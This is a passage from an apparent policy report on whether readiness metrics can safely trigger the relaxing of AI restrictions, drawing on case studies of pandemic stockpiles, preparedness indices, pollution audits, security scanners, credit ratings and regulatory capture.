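An outbreak provides what patching records lack, a test of whether a defence worked when people needed it. The headline figure for a stockpile is usually the number of items a government owns, but shortfalls in condition, delivery and suitability multiply. Suppose a country owns 100 million masks, 80% are usable, officials can deliver half of those in time, and half of the delivered masks filter out the virus. The number that protect anyone is then

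100 million × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 20 million.

### American masks and ventilators in 2020

The US Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines and supplies to supplement what states have in an emergency. When Covid-19 reached the country, the stockpile had about 12 million N95 masks and 30 million surgical masks. Together, these were about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks a severe pandemic would require, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. Another 5 million N95s had expired, and a senior official had just given a Senate committee the wrong count.

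Expired masks may still work. *Inhalation and Exhalation Resistance and Filtration Performance of Stockpiled Air-Purifying Respirators* (Greenawald, Moore and Yorio, 2020) describes how federal scientists collected 3,971 respirators from ten American stockpiles and measured how well they filtered and how easily people could breathe through them. But quantity was a much bigger problem than expiry. The paper puts the number of American healthcare workers who might face a dangerous infection at 18 million, so even with the expired stock there was less than one N95 for each of them.

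Delivery went fairly well. The Department of Health and Human Services runs the stockpile. Its inspector general's audit, *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), reports that staff shipped about 90% of the relevant stock to the states and territories between 11 and 24 March 2020, following a plan written for influenza. The stockpile would have scored well on a readiness metric based on delivery speed, even though it ran out of masks that month.

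The shortage came from earlier decisions about what to buy. Managers gave priority to products unavailable on the open market, such as treatments for chemical or biological attack, and tended to hold less of anything that hospitals could normally order. A former director of the stockpile told the Senate that the budget couldn't cover both. This policy is sensible when one city has an emergency and suppliers elsewhere have spare masks. In a pandemic every country orders at once, so normal supply is a poor guide to what hospitals will be able to get, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call an extremal failure.

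Officials were also working from old information. HHS must review the stockpile every year, but the last review before the pandemic covered 2016, and the interagency group responsible for the reviews didn't meet from 2018 to 2020. GAO's *HHS Should Address Strategic National Stockpile Requirements and Inventory Risks* (2022) adds that HHS's planning reports met few of the legal requirements enacted in 2019 and didn't explain the risks of holding less than the recommended amounts.

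One exercise exposed the gap between the stockpile and real protection before the emergency, but too late for officials to close it. In August 2019, HHS ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day simulation of an influenza pandemic. It showed that manufacturers couldn't meet demand for protective equipment and that other countries would keep their supplies for themselves. HHS OIG notes that HHS issued its report on the exercise in January 2020, the month of the first reported American cases of COVID-19.

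The ventilator count depended more on maintenance. In March 2020 the stockpile had 16,660 ventilators ready for use and 2,425 in what HHS called routine maintenance, the department told FactCheck.org for *Trump Inherited More Ventilators Than Have Been Distributed*. That meant about 87% were ready. But the New York Times' *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (2020) reported that the maintenance contract had lapsed in late summer 2019, that a dispute between two companies had delayed its replacement until late January, and that 2,109 machines were still unavailable on 1 April. California reported that 170 ventilators had arrived broken, though federal officials said the problems were limited to external batteries.

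Even so, the stockpile did not run out. By mid-June HHS had sent out 10,640 ventilators, less than two-thirds of the number ready in March, and a spokesperson said it had fulfilled every request. That claim depends heavily on what counts as a request. Illinois officials said they had asked for 4,000 ventilators and received 450. The New York Times reported that states could not expect a delivery unless patients were at risk of dying within 72 hours without the machines.

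### Britain's influenza stockpile

Britain had also stockpiled for influenza. The National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that the pandemic stockpile contained no gowns. Government advisers had recommended adding them in June 2019, but officials hadn't bought any by the time Covid-19 arrived. Many of the respirators had passed their expiry dates. Officials had some of them tested and put new dates on the boxes, which may have been reasonable but did little to reassure the nurses who opened them.

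The audit also shows the cost of finding a gap late. Between February and July 2020 the government spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of protective equipment, which would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. No plausible stockpile could have held 32 billion items, but a larger one would have given officials more time before they had to buy at peak prices.

The government also supplied hospitals much better than social care. Over the same months, central supplies met about 80% of hospital trusts' estimated need, but only about 10% of the need in adult social care, which includes care homes. A national total of masks and gloves would not have shown this difference.

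The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined the planning behind the stockpile. Its first report, in July 2024, concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Plans focused on influenza and on coping with its effects, and gave too little thought to stopping a different virus from spreading. Hallett found that people in Britain and abroad had believed the country was among the best prepared in the world, and that they were dangerously mistaken.

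### Vaccine for mpox

The first American case in the 2022 global outbreak of mpox, a disease related to smallpox and then called monkeypox, appeared on 18 May. On that day, the American stockpile had 2,400 available doses of JYNNEOS, a vaccine licensed against both diseases, according to GAO's *Mpox Response Highlights Need for HHS to Address Recurring Challenges* (2024). Those doses were meant for laboratory workers and staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and at two doses each, they were enough for 1,200 people.

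Federal officials said in June that the stockpile had enough vaccine for millions of Americans, though the amount depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Doses |
|---|---|
| An older smallpox vaccine, ACAM2000, in the stockpile | More than 100 million |
| JYNNEOS that the manufacturer could still fill into vials from bulk | 15.9 million |
| Finished JYNNEOS that the government owned but the manufacturer held | More than 1 million |
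| JYNNEOS in the immediate inventory on 14 June 2022 | About 72,000 |
| JYNNEOS available on 18 May 2022 | 2,400 |

ACAM2000, the vaccine with the most doses in the stockpile, was of little use in the mpox outbreak. The Arizona Public Health Association's *Why Is the Monkeypox Vaccine in Short Supply* (2022) explains that it contains a live virus that can multiply in the body, and that doctors have linked it to heart problems. It is especially risky for people with weakened immune systems, and the outbreak disproportionately affected people with HIV. Many people might have accepted the risk for protection against smallpox, which used to kill about three in ten of those infected. Mpox killed 55 of the 31,277 Americans with reported cases, so the vaccine's risks were much harder to justify.

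The US had once held far more JYNNEOS. About 28 million doses had passed their three-year expiry date by 2017, and officials repeatedly chose not to replace them, according to *US let 28M monkeypox vaccine doses expire*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of reporting by The New York Times. Another summary, ASCP's *Nearly 20M Doses Of Monkeypox Vaccine Reportedly Expired In US Before Outbreak* (2022), gives about 20 million. The smaller figure seems to be the stock at one time, and the larger one the total that expired over several years.

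The officials put the money into a freeze-dried version of the vaccine because it would last longer, which makes sense for a disease that may never return. But that version was still waiting for approval in 2022, and in the meantime the country had almost no vaccine on hand. The government placed a $143.6 million order for the freeze-dried version in May 2025, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *US exercises $144M option for freeze-dried mpox vaccine supply* (2025).

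Endpoints News' *US considers use of expired monkeypox vaccines amid rising demand for doses* reported that the manufacturer's chief executive thought about half a million expired doses might still be good, and that regulators had begun checking them. On 9 August, regulators also stretched the supply by allowing staff to inject 0.1 millilitres into the skin instead of 0.5 millilitres beneath it, so the same vial could provide up to five times as many doses. The dose count would have jumped without a delivery, but in this case much of the gain was real because an earlier trial had found a similar immune response to the smaller dose.

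GAO reports that the new method also needed different needles and syringes, which HHS did not send with the vaccine. The antiviral drug TPOXX was in the stockpile from the start, but doctors had to register and complete several forms for each patient. Neither source of delay showed up in the inventory. HHS attributed some of the vaccine access problems to local mismanagement.

Audits since then have been mixed. HHS OIG's *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security and Inventory Records* (2025) found the records at one storage site in order, while HHS OIG's *ASPR Established Adequate Controls for Maintaining Physical Security Over Stockpile Site A* found some discrepancies at another. These audits are useful checks on the count, but a site's records can be accurate even if it stocks the wrong supplies. HHS OIG's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned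 To Respond Effectively*, the tracking page for the inspector general's Covid-19 audit, lists all six of the audit's recommendations as open. Government Executive's *Is the strategic national stockpile ready for the next emergency?* (2024) reported, citing another GAO audit, that HHS still hadn't fixed the problems states had when requesting supplies during Covid-19 and mpox.

The National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024) says decades of investment have made the smallpox stockpile far more robust, but it cites the government's struggle to produce and deploy countermeasures quickly during Covid-19 and mpox as a warning. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, accordingly define readiness as a "warm start", which includes both stockpiled supplies and the industrial and scientific capacity to respond to a new threat.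 This capacity may be a better guide to protection against an unfamiliar pathogen than stockpile size, but it is harder to measure.

### The anthrax vaccine and its seller

Most of the money for the stockpile went to other threats. From fiscal years 2015 to 2021, HHS committed nearly $5 billion outside its Covid-19 funds to medical countermeasures, mostly for anthrax and smallpox, according to HSToday's *GAO*, a summary of the 2022 audit. Emergent BioSolutions was for many years the only maker of a licensed anthrax vaccine in the United States. The New York Times found in March 2021 that the company's anthrax vaccines had taken nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget of about $500 million for most of the previous decade.

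The government measured its readiness for anthrax in vaccine doses. Its long-standing goal was 75 million, or three doses each for 25 million people. Because the doses expire after four years, maintaining that stockpile would take almost 19 million new ones a year, even if nobody used the vaccine. Lowering the goal to cover 15 million people would have cut the required purchases by 40%, so the seller had a strong interest in how officials set the goal.

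According to the investigation, Emergent lobbied hard, and its financial interests influenced many purchases that officials were supposed to base on how best to save lives. In 2004 the government ordered 75 million doses of a newer vaccine from a rival, VaxGen, but it cancelled the contract in 2006 when VaxGen fell behind schedule. Emergent bought the rights to that vaccine in 2008, which removed some of its competition.

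Emergent replied that it had invested in protecting the public when almost nobody else would, and that the country was better prepared as a result. This is reasonable, since hardly any customers besides governments want an anthrax vaccine. Officials made a similar case. The former director testified that the stockpile should concentrate on what the market couldn't supply quickly in an emergency. The threat was also real, since the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five Americans.

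The influence was on how the metric was defined: which threats count, how many people to cover and which product qualifies. The doses were real, so this wasn't gaming. Nobody knows what a disinterested panel would have bought, and if terrorists had released anthrax in 2020, the same spending would probably look farsighted. The case still supports the premise that those who gain from a readiness target will try to shape it. The stake here was a few hundred million dollars a year, which is small compared with the revenue of a leading AI developer.

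### How two preparedness scores work

Some organisations have tried to score preparedness as a whole, not just stockpiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index in October 2019. Researchers at the Economist Intelligence Unit used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries. They grouped the answers into six categories: prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the risk environment, including political stability. A weighted average gave each country a score from 0 to 100. Many questions ask whether a law, plan or facility exists, so the score leans towards coverage, though some ask for evidence that a country has tested its plans.

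The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index with a score of 83.5 out of 100. The United Kingdom was second with 77.9, and the average was about 40. The publishers warned that no country was fully prepared. President Trump held up the ranking at a White House briefing in February 2020 as evidence that the United States was ready, but the Index also ranked it 175th of 195 countries for access to healthcare. Because the overall score is a weighted average, excellent laboratories can offset poor access to healthcare, even though they can't make up for patients in an epidemic who put off seeing a doctor because of the cost.

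The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluation, introduced in 2016, relies more on direct inspection. A government volunteers, scores itself, and then hosts a team of outside experts for about a week. The experts can look beyond the paperwork during the visit, but they must agree on the final scores with the government's own officials. The second version had 49 indicators in 19 areas, from laboratories to food safety, each scored from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). Analysts often convert the average to a "ready score" out of 100.

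### Scores and Covid-19 deaths

Both scores did poorly in early comparisons with Covid-19 data. In 2020, Haider and colleagues found that neither was correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died of it. Aitken and colleagues reported the same year that countries with higher Index scores had more cases and deaths.

The relationship between Index scores and deaths changed as the pandemic went on. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) followed the larger countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early on, higher scores went with more deaths per head, with a correlation of 0.52, so a study that stopped after three months would have found the Index misleading. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. The early pattern may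 have arisen because the virus reached rich, well-connected countries first.

A 2022 study in The Lancet, covering 177 countries up to September 2021, still found no meaningful link between either preparedness score and the rate of infection or the share of infected people who died, after adjusting for age and other factors. Higher trust was associated with fewer infections. If the associations were causal, the study estimated, raising every country at least to Denmark's level of trust between people would have cut infections by about 40%. Neither preparedness score had given much weight to trust or similar factors.

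Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about the Index in *BMJ Global Health*. They estimated all deaths above the normal level, including those that governments hadn't attributed to Covid-19, and adjusted for each country's age structure. Higher scores were then associated with fewer deaths, but the association disappeared without the age adjustment. The researchers included one of the people who led the Index's development and several staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which publishes it. They therefore had an interest in the Index performing well, though that is no reason to dismiss the result.

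### Why the studies disagree

Two corrections, for unreported deaths and for age, account for much of the disagreement. Suppose country A scores 80, has an elderly population and reports all of its 2,000 deaths per million people. Country B scores 40, has a young population and reports only 200 of its 1,000 deaths per million. A's reported death rate is ten times B's, but only twice B's once researchers count the missing deaths. If A's older population makes each infection four times as deadly, adjusting for age lowers A's rate to 500, half of B's, so the country with the higher score now has the better outcome.

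*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* compares countries 300 days after their first reported case, holding income constant. Each additional 10% on the Index was associated with 3% more reported deaths, but with 7% fewer deaths after correction for unreported ones, and 10% fewer after adjustment for age as well. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and only just. The Joint External Evaluation did rather better, especially its detection scores. Better-prepared countries also keep more complete records, which can make their outcomes look worse.

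Age matters less when researchers compare similar countries. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, adjusted the figures for age in a selection of countries and found that their ranking hardly changed, with rank correlations above 0.95. The adjustment makes the most difference in a worldwide sample that includes both young, poor countries and old, rich ones.

It is unclear whether the Index measures preparedness or wealth. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries and found that those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 on the Index and emerging ones 47, and within each group the link was mostly too weak to detect. They conclude that such scores indicate a country's general capacity better than they predict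 deaths among similar countries.

The result is a little less damaging than it sounds. Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves each group with few countries and a narrower range of scores, which would weaken even a real link. The scores also came from the 2021 edition of the Index, published when the pandemic was nearly two years old. In a model that allowed for economic group, higher scores for detection and risk environment still predicted lower mortality in 2021, while the other four categories contributed little.

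The Lancet study had already adjusted for age, so age adjustment can't explain why its results differ from those of Ledesma and colleagues. It analysed infections and deaths per infection separately and controlled for more national characteristics. Controlling for something that preparedness helps to produce, such as a better health system, can hide a real effect, while failing to control for wealth can create a false one. All the worldwide studies also rely on estimates for countries that don't register deaths properly. If those estimates and the preparedness score are both based partly on healthcare quality, part of the link between the score and deaths may come from the method.

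Judged against properly measured deaths, the Index was probably a weak but real guide to which countries would cope better with Covid-19. A guide that weak is a poor trigger for relaxing AI restrictions. Squaring Goldschmidt's correlation of 0.55 (ignoring the sign) gives 0.30, so by the simple arithmetic of the 70-point example, less than a third of a high score's apparent advantage would be real.

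### What one pandemic can and can't test

Covid-19 tested the scores in nearly every country, but against only one virus, which spread through the air, often from people without symptoms, and killed mostly the old. Countries could rank quite differently against a pathogen that an attacker had chosen to get around existing vaccines. Mpox tested the American stockpile again two years later, and different supplies ran short. With so few emergencies, an official can learn that a metric missed a particular weakness but can't estimate how often it will mislead.

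The emergencies are also weak evidence of a Goodhart effect. No government had promised to lift a restriction when its mask count or Index score reached a threshold, so few people had much reason to inflate either. Masks ran out because officials assumed they could buy more. Reviews lapsed, and vaccine expired while a better version was on its way. These failures came from neglect and from proxies that had never measured protection well. Emergent is the main exception, and the pressure in that case was on the choice of what to count. Targets that governments set during the pandemic, such as those for daily Covid-19 tests, created more reason to game the figures.

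A trigger would also follow one country as its score rose, whereas the studies here compare countries with one another. None has tested whether raising a country's score improves its response to a pandemic. If a government raised its Index score from 50 to 70 just by passing laws and publishing plans, the result could be a causal failure, as with masks bought without a distribution system. To test this, researchers would need to compare how countries that had raised their scores by different amounts fared in another pandemic.

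## Studies of measurement by parties with a stake

Emergent made money from a stockpile target, but nobody could compare that target with one chosen by people who had nothing to gain. Researchers in other fields have made such comparisons by repeating interested parties' measurements, planting faults for those parties to find, or observing what happened when nobody was measuring.

An interested party can falsify a figure, improve only what the figure counts, or shape the definition of what it counts. A repeat measurement exposes a falsified figure. It doesn't help if a factory really was clean on the day of the test but dirty the rest of the week, or if the limit itself is too lax.

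### Factory audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to file yearly audits of their air and water pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. The state regulator can fine a factory that fails, close it, or cut off its water and electricity, so an auditor who reports high pollution may not be hired again. Auditors usually charged about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some were probably not taking all the measurements.

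In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their trial covered all 473 eligible plants around two large cities and put a randomly chosen half on new terms for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

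Towards the end of the study, the engineers also back-checked plants on the old terms. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit, but the back-checks found that only 41% were. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the audits overstated the share of compliant readings by 29 percentage points. The new terms reduced false reports of compliance by 23 points, or about 80%.

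Some audit firms worked under the old and new terms at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new terms applied. The improvement therefore came from the terms, not from recruiting more honest auditors.

Plants on the new terms also cut their pollution. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, presumably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

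Honest measurement also made the cleaner group of plants look worse. Auditors on the old terms reported 83% of readings as compliant, compared with about 68% for those on the new terms. Under a rule that relaxed a restriction at 80%, only the plants with the unreliable audits would have qualified, although the other plants were somewhat cleaner. A government that improves its readiness measurements should expect a similar drop, and anyone who wants restrictions relaxed early could cite it as a reason to go back to the old method.

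Duflo and colleagues introduced the new terms as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but every auditor on the new terms became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump. About 30% of plants filed no audit in a typical year, under either set of terms. The trial changed who chose, paid and checked the auditor but left the penalties for pollution unchanged. It therefore shows how unreliable a figure can become when the measurer depends on the party being measured, but provides little evidence of how much worse a trigger would make the figure.

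### Payment-card scanners

Online shops that accept card payments also choose and pay the company that scans their security. They need a scan every quarter to keep their account with the bank that handles the payments.

For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2020), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They ordered scans from six services, four of them approved by the card industry's standards council. After each scan they fixed only the flaws the service required them to fix, until it certified the shop. All six services certified it with serious flaws still in place.

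| Service | Approved | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop | Of those left, found but waived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| $2,995 and $495 a year (two services, same scanner) | Yes | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

Fixing one flaw sometimes removed another, so the columns don't always add up to 29.

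The services had missed most of the remaining flaws. For example, none detected that the shop sent customers' login details unencrypted. The shop's logs recorded between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests from each scanner, many of which tested for the kinds of flaw that the scanners then missed. Weak technology therefore seems a more likely explanation for the missed flaws than leniency towards the customer.

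The waivers are more suspicious. All six services found that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database. The council's guide says this should automatically fail a shop, but only two services demanded a fix. Not every waiver was improper, since the rules didn't require shops to fix three of the 29 flaws. But a service that knowingly certifies a shop with a disqualifying flaw comes close to falsifying a figure.

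Rahaman and colleagues suggest that scanning services may be lenient because a strict service could lose frustrated customers to a lenient one. They didn't test this, which would have required comparing the same scanners when the shop paid and when somebody else did, as the Gujarat trial did with auditors. There were too few services to learn much from their prices, though the most expensive scanner let more flaws through than one costing less than a tenth as much.

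Shops also fill in a questionnaire about their own security. Outside scanners can check only 31 of the 340 answers in the longest version, and the researchers found no direct legal penalty for lying. DNA suppliers' declarations under the 2024 framework were similar.

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Sometimes a figure is accurate but the behaviour that produced it is temporary. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on fine particles in the air. If a county exceeds them, its factories need stricter controls and the federal government can block its highway money. To save about $12 million a year, the EPA lets many monitoring sites measure only every sixth day, and it publishes the dates in advance.

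Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days around sites that measured pollution once every six days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and there was almost none when its air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and at the six-day sites the gap disappeared once a monitor was retired. Since hardly anything else in nature or business follows a six-day cycle, the monitoring schedule is by far the most likely cause.

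A gap of this size can change whether a county meets the limit. Suppose a county's particle level is 15.7 micrograms per cubic metre on five of every six days and 7% lower, 14.6, on the sixth. Its true average is 15.5, which is above the annual limit of 15 that applied at the time. The monitor runs only on the sixth day, so it records 14.6 and the county passes. This example assumes that the 7% gap lasts all year and that the satellite difference matches the difference at ground level, neither of which is certain.

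The study is less clear about who was responsible. Local governments can issue public warnings to ask residents and businesses to pollute less. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, these warnings were 10% more likely on monitoring days, which suggests that officials helped coordinate the cuts. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, a highly polluting industry that often runs below capacity and can presumably slow down for a day. Neither pattern proves that a particular official or factory manager acted because of the schedule.

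The counties in this study improved only what was counted. A company could similarly update its systems the week before a scheduled scan and ignore them afterwards. Both that scan and a second one the next day would show well-patched systems.

The average gap of 1.6% is small given the money at stake, probably because lowering a whole county's pollution for a day takes work by many people. An auditor in Gujarat, by contrast, only had to write down a different number. In both places, though, the distortion was greatest near the limit, as the theory of triggers predicts.

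### Credit ratings that lowered capital requirements

In the closest parallel to a readiness trigger, a high score relaxed a restriction on American banks. A commercial mortgage-backed security starts as a pool of loans on offices, shops, hotels and similar buildings. An investment bank divides the pool into slices, and losses fall on the lowest slice first. Rating agencies decide how much of the pool must be in lower slices for the top slice to get the best rating, AAA. This share is called subordination.

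Suppose a pool of $100 million loses $15 million. If the agencies required a 30% cushion, the AAA slice is $70 million and loses nothing. If they required only 12%, the AAA slice is $88 million and loses $3 million. The seller can sell more AAA bonds from the same loans with the smaller cushion.

American banks must hold capital against their investments as protection against losses. Until the end of 2001, they needed 8 cents of capital for every dollar of these securities rated BBB or higher. From January 2002, they needed only 1.6 cents for those rated AAA or AA, while the requirement for BBB stayed at 8 cents, so a better rating could cut a bank's requirement by up to 80%.

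Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, examined what happened next, using data on 582 pools. Relative to company bonds with the same ratings, investors began accepting lower returns on commercial mortgage securities rated AAA and AA, but not on those rated BBB. The share of outstanding commercial mortgage securities rated AA or higher rose from 86% in 1998 to about 95% by 2007.

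Stanton and Wallace also compared upgrades of securities backed by commercial mortgages with upgrades of securities backed by home loans, for which the capital rule hadn't changed. They modeled the odds that, when an agency changed the rating of a bond initially rated below AA, the new rating was AA or better. Those odds were about a fifth as high for commercial securities as for residential ones in 1998–2000, and about six times as high in 2002.

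The agencies kept reducing the cushion even though the loans hadn't become safer. Loans averaged between 65% and 70% of the value of the buildings in every year from 1995 to 2008. If the agencies had still required the cushions of 2000 for securities issued in 2005, the most senior bonds in most pools would have avoided losses in the financial crisis. *What is subordination about*, by An et al., also rejected the idea that the cushions simply reflected credit risk.

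The evidence that ratings became too generous is strong, but how much the capital rule contributed is less clear. The cushions had been shrinking since 1997, five years before the rule took effect. The difference in upgrades appeared in 2001, and Stanton and Wallace attribute this early start to the rule already being public. But the difference had almost vanished by 2004 and 2005, when the rule was still in force. Banks also held less than a tenth of these securities. Insurers held about half, and their capital requirement for AAA bonds was the same before and after 2002. Banks may still have been the buyers who set the price.

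A buyer normally objects when a seller exaggerates quality, but here the bank that bought the bond wanted the high rating as much as the seller did, because it lowered the bank's capital requirement. Even sophisticated investors paid high prices for top-rated bonds, although everyone could see that the cushions against losses were shrinking. With a readiness trigger, an AI developer, its customers and a government hoping for economic growth might all welcome a high score. The people who would suffer from a false release would have no part in the transaction, and publishing the method might not be enough to protect them.

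### Proving that somebody shaped a definition

Stanton and Wallace show that the meaning of AAA became looser, but not that anyone asked the agencies to loosen it. Influencing a definition is the hardest of these acts to prove, because there is seldom a correct definition to compare with the one in use.

In the literature on regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that each company in an industry has a lot at stake and can organise, while each member of the public loses too little to bother. By that reasoning, an AI developer would follow every meeting about the definition of readiness, and hardly any of the people the restriction protects would know about the meetings.

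Stigler's critics replied that a strong interest in a rule doesn't guarantee control over it, since regulation often goes against industry. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed to the strict environmental laws that Congress passed despite business opposition, and to airline deregulation, which most large airlines had fought.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the 2014 collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They ask scholars to show what the public interest required, that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry deliberately caused the shift. This standard is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest requires. It also excludes what the legal scholar James Kwak, in the same collection, calls "cultural capture", in which a regulator can adopt an industry's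 outlook simply by working with its experts every day, without anyone intending it.

Each case here meets part of the standard. For the mortgage securities, the later losses provide a benchmark and the shrinking cushions show the shift, but there is no record of who pushed for it. For the anthrax vaccine, the lobbying is on record, but there is no agreed figure for how many doses the country needed.

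In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that many audit readings clustered just below the legal limit, while back-check readings did not, and more than 40% of the back-check readings were above the limit. This rules out the possibility that the audit readings clustered because industry had obtained a limit its plants could narrowly meet, since the back-checks would then have clustered there too. It doesn't show that the limit was strict enough to protect anyone's health.

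The best evidence that an interested party had influenced a readiness metric would probably be a series of drafts. Suppose the first draft counted DNA suppliers that had stopped a hidden test order, and the final version, at a developer's request, counted suppliers with a written screening policy instead. A defender of the final version could still argue that test orders cost too much or reveal weaknesses to attackers, and both arguments have some merit.

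### Parties that gain from a low score

Everyone suspected of distorting a figure in these studies stood to gain from a good result. A readiness trigger would also involve people who want a bad result, either because they think the AI system is too dangerous to release whatever the defences or for commercial reasons. Stigler's theory covers the commercial motive too, since he expected established companies to use regulation to keep competitors out. For example, a company that already sells gated access to a powerful model could lose customers if a restriction on open-weight models ended.

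The simplest way to prevent a release is to set a level that nobody can meet. "Every DNA supplier must pass a test" sounds reasonable. But if there are 200 suppliers and each has an independent 99% chance of passing, the chance that all of them pass is

0.99²⁰⁰ = 0.13, or 13%.

Rahaman and colleagues ran up to 17 checks on each of 1,203 websites that took card payments. Only 6% of the sites had no violations, and 14% had none that should have cost them their certificate. Yet most had presumably passed their official scans, because banks require it. A large part of the failures came from one check, on whether a site verifies code that it loads from elsewhere. Without that check, at least 34% of sites would have had no disqualifying violation. Someone with a stake in the result could therefore change it considerably by arguing that the check is essential or that it is a technicality.

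Opponents of release can also make the required level harder to reach once society approaches it. For instance, adding the makers of short DNA strands to the screening count would be obstruction if the only purpose were to delay release, but a sensible correction if attackers had learned to assemble short strands. Coverage falls by the same amount either way, so an observer would have to judge the reasons for the change, and each side will tend to distrust the other's reasons.

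It is unclear which side would apply more pressure. If Stigler is right, most of it would favour release, unless a rival company or a well-funded campaign defended the public's interest in keeping the restriction. None of these studies tests this, because none includes a party that gained from a bad score.

### How far the results carry over to AI

In Gujarat, the factory that needed a good report chose the person who wrote it. Most readiness figures come from people with much less to gain from relaxing AI restrictions. A hospital that reports its stock of masks, or a volunteer who fixes flaws in open-source software, gains almost nothing when an AI company is allowed to release a model. A DNA supplier cares about its own customers and costs. The 29-point gap in Gujarat is therefore a poor predictor of how much a trigger would inflate their reports.

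These parties may still misreport for reasons of their own. A supplier that needs a certificate to sell to federally funded laboratories has much the same incentive to misreport as an online shop that needs one for its bank, whatever happens to AI. Hospitals could even understate their supplies to get a bigger budget. These errors would affect a trigger based on the reports, but the trigger would not be their cause.

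A metric is harder to manipulate when it averages reports from many organizations. Suppose 500 hospitals score their own readiness, and the metric is their average score. If an AI company persuades ten of them to add 30 points each, the average rises by only 0.6 points. Moving it far would take a much larger conspiracy, which someone would probably reveal.

That protection is lost when somebody combines the reports. Suppose 400 of the hospitals are large and score 70, and 100 are small and score 40, so the average is 64. If the official who compiles the figure leaves out the small hospitals, the average rises by 6 points to 70, ten times the effect of the ten false reports. No hospital has lied, and the official may have a respectable reason, such as that small hospitals transfer their serious cases anyway. A company that wanted an early release would do better to argue for that exclusion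 than to approach hospitals one by one.

Metrics also differ in how many parties produce them. A single agency counts the American stockpile. The best public count of AI-discovered software flaws and their patches comes from Anthropic, which develops the kind of model a trigger would restrict. Figures like these, produced by one party with a direct stake, resemble the Gujarat audits much more than a survey of hospitals does.

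Governments may have the most influence of all. The local officials in Zou's study probably wanted to spare their counties a costly penalty rather than please any one factory, and they could ask everyone to cut back on monitoring days. A national government that hoped to gain from releasing an AI system, or feared falling behind another country, could have a similar motive, and it would usually appoint the people who compile the readiness score.

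## Cases where readiness figures were used to withdraw protection

Governments have sometimes promised to end a protective measure once they could show it was safe. In spring 2020, Britain's government said it would ease its Covid-19 lockdown when the country had passed five tests. From 2010, NATO said its troops would hand over to Afghan forces as those forces became able to take charge. In both cases, the institutions planning to end the measure also compiled most of the readiness figures.

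### Britain's five tests

Raab (2020), in *Foreign Secretary's statement on coronavirus (COVID-19)*, set out the tests on 16 April, while Boris Johnson, the prime minister, was recovering from the disease:

1. The National Health Service (NHS) can provide enough critical care across the country.
2. Daily deaths show a sustained and consistent fall.
3. Reliable data show infections decreasing to manageable levels.
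4. Testing capacity, protective equipment and other operational matters are in hand, with enough supply for future demand.
5. Changes to the rules will not risk a second peak of infections that overwhelms the NHS.

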